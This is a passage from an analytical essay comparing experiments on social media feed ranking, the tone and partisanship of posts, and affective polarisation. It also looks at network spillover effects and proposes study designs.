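The sizes of the effects do not justify concluding that the tone of posts matters and their political side does not. Among participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, one standard deviation of the thermometer gap was 35 degrees. On that scale, the 0.12 standard deviations that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out on Facebook would be 4.2 degrees, about twice the two-degree effect of removing hostile posts from X. The Facebook experiment could therefore have missed an effect as large as the one on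 X, although it may have been precise enough to detect a smaller change in affective polarisation, since the 0.12 had to cover all eight attitudes.

The two experiments also changed very different amounts of political content. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine tenths of the hostile posts, which had made up 10.6 per cent of the feed, so they removed nearly one post in ten. By the rough estimate above, Nyhan and colleagues removed enough like-minded political posts to account for about one post in a hundred. A fair comparison would change the same number of political posts in both experiments.

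Facebook users in the experiments by Nyhan and Guess and their colleagues saw less uncivil content, but their feelings did not measurably change. General rudeness may matter less than hostility between parties, or the reduction may have been too small. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, ranking toxic posts lower and bridging posts higher had a larger effect than only ranking bridging posts higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding news from varied sources worked about as well as ranking toxic posts lower.

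The best-supported conclusion is that reducing hostility can warm people's feelings a little, but making feeds less one-sided has not yet been shown to do so reliably. To separate the two effects, researchers could give each person one of four feeds with the same number of political posts. The posts would be either hostile or civil, and either mostly from the person's own side or evenly mixed. If the civil feeds produced warmer feelings whatever the mix, changing tone would be more useful for a platform than changing the mix.

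### When everyone's feed changes

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few people and left everyone else's unchanged. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, users would also read posts by people whose own feeds had changed.

A simple calculation shows how this could enlarge an effect. Suppose a new ranking makes the posts that people read less hostile by an amount d, and people respond by writing posts that are less hostile by a fraction b of that. Their friends then read those milder posts and become a little milder themselves, and so on. The total reduction in hostility is

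d + bd + b²d + … = d / (1 − b)

The total is 1.25 times what an experiment on scattered individuals would produce if b is 0.2, and twice what it would produce if b is 0.5. Nobody has measured b for partisan hostility in these experiments. The tiny effects Kramer and colleagues found suggest that b may be small for ordinary emotional language, at least over a week.

People who post for a living have a stronger reason to change what they write. Imagine a commentator, Lena, whose insults reach 300,000 people and whose careful explanations reach 100,000. If researchers hide her insults from 30 of her readers, the insults still reach 299,970 people, and she has no reason to write differently. If the platform ranks insults lower for everyone and hers reach only 50,000, her explanations will reach more people than her insults. She would then switch to writing explanations, and her followers would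 see fewer insults even in a chronological feed.

Something like the reverse seems to have happened on Facebook. In 2018 the company changed its ranking to give more weight to comments and other interactions between users. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, a Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent. One party's estimate is weak evidence of how much the ranking mattered, but the party had good reason to watch which posts did well.

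Guess and Gauthier and their colleagues moved people to chronological feeds, but those people still read posts by users who wanted to do well under the algorithm. If the algorithm had made those users' posts angrier, people with chronological feeds and people with algorithmic feeds would both have read the angrier posts, and comparing the two groups would have missed that part of the algorithm's influence.

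Stray and colleagues expect these wider effects to increase the benefits of their rankers, because less polarised users share posts that are less polarising and authors would have an incentive to write constructively. That is plausible but not certain, since authors might learn to write insults that the software wrongly classifies as reasoned argument, or the angriest users might move to another platform and take their followers with them. An experiment on individuals cannot show which would happen.

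Open platforms may make better tests possible. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe how researchers can change the ranking of posts on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds and other components, without the company's cooperation. Researchers could assign whole communities to different rankings, so that most people who read and answer one another would have the same kind of feed. They could then measure how the posts themselves changed, as well as how people reacted to them.

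None of the experiments described here varied the accuracy of recommendations. Switching to a chronological feed removes the predictions, but it also changes which accounts appear and how popular the posts are. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Ranking hostile posts lower changes which posts the platform favors, but it may still predict clicks or replies as accurately as before.

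A platform could test the effect of accuracy directly by giving some users a weaker version of its prediction model, for example one trained on less data. Both versions would have to predict the same responses, weight them the same way and choose from the same posts. Researchers could then ask users each week how angry they felt and how warmly they felt toward the other party, and compare the average and spread of the answers between the two groups.
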